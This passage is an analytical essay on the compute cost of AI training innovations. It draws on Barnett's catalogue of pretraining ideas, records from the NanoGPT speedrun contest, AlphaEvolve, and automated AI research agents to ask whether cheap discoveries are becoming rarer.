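The closest thing to such a count is Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He concluded that governments probably would not slow AI research by limiting access to compute alone. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100 chips.

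Nine of the 36 used negligible compute. Most of these were ways to get the same result faster, so a few training steps were enough to test them. But five of the nine needed more than eight H100s, so they were cheap only for people who already had the machines. One of the five, a 2021 method for dividing a model among many chips, needed a cluster with the capacity of about 480 H100s.

For the other 27, the compute per innovation rose by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Computing power per dollar improved by about 1.3 times a year, so the cost in dollars roughly doubled annually. Grouping the entries in Barnett's list by date shows the change:

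| Published | Innovations | With negligible compute | Below 10²¹ FLOP, including negligible | Median of the non-negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 2021–2022 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 2023 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 × 10²³ |

At the GPT-3 price, 10²¹ FLOP costs about $14,000. By that standard, half of the innovations were cheap, but none of those from 2024 were.

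The last row is weaker evidence than it seems that cheap discoveries are becoming rarer. At least six of its eight entries came from DeepSeek's or Meta's own work. A company can put its own idea into its next model at once, but somebody has to notice and test an outsider's idea first. Muon is missing from the catalogue because neither model used it, although it set its contest record almost three months before DeepSeek released V3. A catalogue built from Moonshot's Kimi K2 would include Muon, so its 2024 row would have at least one cheap idea.

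The compute needed to develop an idea can also grow each year while shrinking relative to what companies use. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, training Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 took about 116 times as much compute as training GPT-3 in 2020, an increase of about 3.1 times a year. If the compute needed for innovations grew by 2.53 times a year, it fell by about a fifth annually as a share of a large training run. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and the upper end of Barnett's interval would reverse the result. Still, the amounts are small by corporate standards. The entry in his data that used the most compute, a 2024 study of training models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3's training run. At the price DeepSeek paid for computation in V3's final run, that is about $650,000. Anthropic spent as much on compute and infrastructure every nine minutes in the third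 quarter of 2026.

Barnett acknowledges that his figures can easily be off by a factor of two, because the papers he drew on did not always report enough detail. For example, he puts the Chinchilla experiments at 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, while the average of that study's published compute budgets suggests about 2.5 × 10²³. He also notes that he leaves out earlier work that an innovation built on, later studies that confirmed it at scale, and everything used only in closed models.

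The most important omission from his figures is failed experiments. If good ideas are getting harder to find, researchers have to run more failed trials for each success, so the full cost of a discovery could be rising much faster than his figure of 2.53 times a year. On the other hand, researchers short of compute could have run leaner experiments, so his totals may exceed the minimum cost of each innovation.

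The catalogue also excludes post-training, which accounts for several of the cheapest discoveries since 2020, including direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It shows rising costs in one part of the field but doesn't cover the part where ideas are cheapest to test.

### The record of a public contest

The NanoGPT contest avoids some of these problems because the training text, the target loss and the eight H100 chips stay the same. Contributors may change almost everything else, including the model's design. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page, lists dated records up to early 2025. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, extends the series to 77 records by 36 contributors.

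| Period | Improvements | Training time | Average speedup per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 45 to 2.93 minutes | 15% |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 56 | 3.00 to 1.43 minutes | 1.3% |

The second period starts slightly higher because the organizers changed the timing rules. Contributors set about four records a month in that period, up from two or three, but each record brought less than a tenth of the gain that earlier records did.

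This looks like falling research productivity, meaning less progress for each unit of research effort. One measure of productivity is r, which Epoch AI calls the returns to software research. When total research effort to date doubles, efficiency is multiplied by 2^r, so if r is 1, efficiency also doubles. If each record counts as one unit of effort, going from 10 records to 20 cut the time from 7.2 to 2.93 minutes, which gives an r of about 1.3. Going from 20 to 76 gives about 0.55. Records are a crude measure of effort, since one may take an afternoon and another several weeks, but the fall in r is large.

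Much of the evidence on whether cheap discoveries are becoming rarer concerns where the early gains came from. With help from an AI system, METR sorted the records by whether contributors imported a known technique, adapted one or invented something new.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7x |
| Adapted | 3.0x |
| Invented | 1.6x |

Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. Most of the others updated an old program with methods the field already knew. Contributors could make these changes cheaply because others had already done the research, but a backlog of known methods eventually runs out. In November 2024, for instance, a contributor switched the program to a newly released software library for attention and cut the time from 7.2 to 5 minutes.

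Later contributors had to rely more on their own ideas, and about a third of the records after the first 20 were inventions, including an attention mechanism that METR considers to have no clear precedent. But Muon alone cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26, while the roughly nineteen later inventions together gave a factor of only about 1.27. That is about 1.3% each, the same as the average late record.

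A pause in new records doesn't necessarily mean that the ideas have run out. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds. Many of the improvements behind that drop had not been published anywhere else, and some of the contest's most original entries came around December 2025.

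Trials also became cheaper as the program got faster. At $2 per GPU-hour, one run cost $12 at the start and about 38 cents by March 2026. Contributors could try about thirty times as many ideas for the same money, which may explain why small improvements still seemed worth pursuing.

It is harder to say how well the contest represents the whole field. Because the training text is fixed, contributors cannot find gains from better data, and Jordan says that some of the methods are unlikely to work at scale. But the gains did carry over to somewhat larger models. By October 2024 the program was about 3.5 times as fast as the original, and scaling it up to 1.5 billion parameters cut the cost of matching GPT-2 by a factor of 2.5. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, an analysis by one of the researchers behind the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, also finds similar gains at different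 sizes, though slightly larger ones in small models. It estimates that the improvement in efficiency, spread over 2019 to 2026, was about 1.6 times a year. The contest improved more than sixfold a year because it packed several years of accumulated ideas into a few months.

### Candidates from 2025 and 2026

R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the most recent cheap idea discussed so far whose large gain many other developers have confirmed. Several later ideas were cheap, or may have been, but their gains are smaller or less certain.

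One example from the contest is bigram hash embedding. A language model normally looks up a list of numbers for each token it reads, and this method also looks up a list for each pair of neighboring tokens. A table with a row for every possible pair would be enormous, so a simple formula called a hash assigns the pairs to fewer rows, and some pairs share a row. The program adds the result to the model's internal numbers at every layer, so less of the layers' computation goes to working out common word combinations. METR traces the idea to a 2017 paper on hashed embeddings and to Engram, a design from DeepSeek. A single trial took less than two minutes on eight chips and cost under a dollar. METR rates the idea as deep but does not group it with Muon, its example of a contribution that developers adopted widely.

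Two other candidates come from AlphaEvolve, a system in which Google's Gemini models rewrite computer programs. A fast Gemini model proposes many changes, and a stronger one suggests better ones. An automatic test scores each new program, and the best become the starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the calculation had taken up only about 5% of that time.

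A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported a much larger gain at a customer, the payments company Klarna, which used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. The difference between this and the 1% gain on Gemini fits Christiano's argument, because Google's specialists had presumably worked on Gemini's program for years. A big gain at a company that does not specialize in training models is little evidence of what the frontier laboratories have missed.

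The last candidate comes from Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next idea. A presentation published by AI Engineer (2026) reports that the system improved nanochat, the small GPT-2-level model, so that it reached the same loss 1.3 times as fast. The system started from a program that dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had already worked on.

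| Candidate | Cost of finding it | Claimed gain | Evidence at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram hash embedding | Under $1 per trial, total unknown | Part of a series averaging 1.3% per record | None in METR's account |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication | Not published | 1% of Gemini's training time | In use, by Google's account |
| AlphaEvolve at Klarna | Not published | 2x training speed on one model | One company's model |
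| Recursive's nanochat program | Not published | 1.3x | Small model only |

None of the four reaches a threefold gain. Their developers reported three of them without saying what the search cost, so outsiders can't confirm that those three were cheap. The oldest of the four dates from 2025, and a count of proven ideas would be too low for a period this recent. Muon also had little evidence behind it in its first months.

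### What automated search adds

AI agents might find cheap discoveries that people have missed, or they might use up the small remaining gains faster. The clearest evidence comes from the NanoGPT contest, because agents and people work on the same program there.

By April 2026, AI systems had shared credit with people for four records. *Aster* (2026) lists three of the gains as 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%, close to the average gain from human records in the same period. The third, by the Aster system, took eight rounds and cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by using the chips' memory more efficiently. Another system found that the program was not applying one of its settings, an error people had overlooked for months. METR could not tell how much guidance the agents had or how often they had failed.

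In June, Recursive's system took the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, a gain of 2.8%. That is about twice the usual step.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. They used about 14,000 chip-hours, or $28,000 at $2 an hour, and cut the record from 2,990 steps, set by people, to 2,930. The agents depended on people's latest records. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and the agents failed to improve on the starting point.

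By August the record claimed by people stood at 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published that month, describes 153 further runs with 18 models. The agents had no internet access and started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. The chips for that run would cost about $3,300 at the same hourly price, before the charge for using the model. After 24 hours, Fable 5's best run had closed 41% of the gap, while the best run by GPT-5.5, one of the models behind the May result, had closed 8%.

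Newer models are much better at this work. Most of them came up with the same ideas, but the stronger ones repeated experiments with borderline results, returned to ideas that had failed under earlier settings and removed parts that no longer helped. Yet Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Some of the methods were probably in the models' training data, which would make it easier to approach a record that people had already set. Agents did worse in another company's test, which Prime Intellect cites, recovering less than a tenth of five months of human progress.

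So far, agents have mostly sped up the tuning and combining of known methods. If developers use them widely, small cheap gains should become rarer because agents will find them soon after they become possible. This wouldn't reduce the supply of ideas like chain-of-thought prompting, whose discoverers had to ask a question for which nobody had defined a score.

### Large experiments as the constraint

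Another view is that ideas were never scarce. Small experiments are cheap and promising results are common, but most of these results disappear in larger models. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas work only in larger models. Preference training and reasoning training would probably have been wasted effort on a model like GPT-2, so a team limited to small models might have rejected both.

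To see the effect on costs, suppose a small test costs $1,000 and one idea in fifty looks promising. A large test costs $500,000, and one promising idea in ten passes it.

| Stage | Tests needed for one success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 | $500,000 |
| Large | 10 | $5 million |

Agents that made the small tests ten times cheaper would lower the total from $5.5 million to $5.05 million, a saving of only 8%. They would help much more if they could predict which ideas will survive the large test, since raising the chance of survival from one in ten to one in five would halve the total.

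Epoch AI also points to the two scale-dependent changes behind most of the measured efficiency gain since the LSTM. If that pattern continues, developers will get most of their progress by training larger models with a few good methods, and research effort alone will achieve less than it seems to. This bears on the debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress. In the usual model, runaway progress requires r to be above 1, and published estimates fall on both sides. Epoch AI thinks many of these estimates count gains from larger training runs as gains from research effort.

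This view is compatible with Barnett's finding that half of the innovations in his catalogue needed so little compute. He counts the first experiments, while the constraint applies mainly to the later ones that show whether an idea still works in a large model. Muon's developers, for example, could test it for a few hundred dollars, but two years later researchers still disagree about how much it helps at scale.

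The evidence for a compute constraint is weaker for improvements that do not depend on scale. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved a good deal in a year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. Developers may be able to keep finding better training text, or better problems for reinforcement learning, without running ever larger experiments.

Epoch AI's author still expects that large gains requiring no extra compute will be hard to find, because otherwise someone would already have found them. This argument repeats Christiano's premise, so it can't settle whether the premise is true. Someone reasoning the same way in 2021 would have ruled out FlashAttention.
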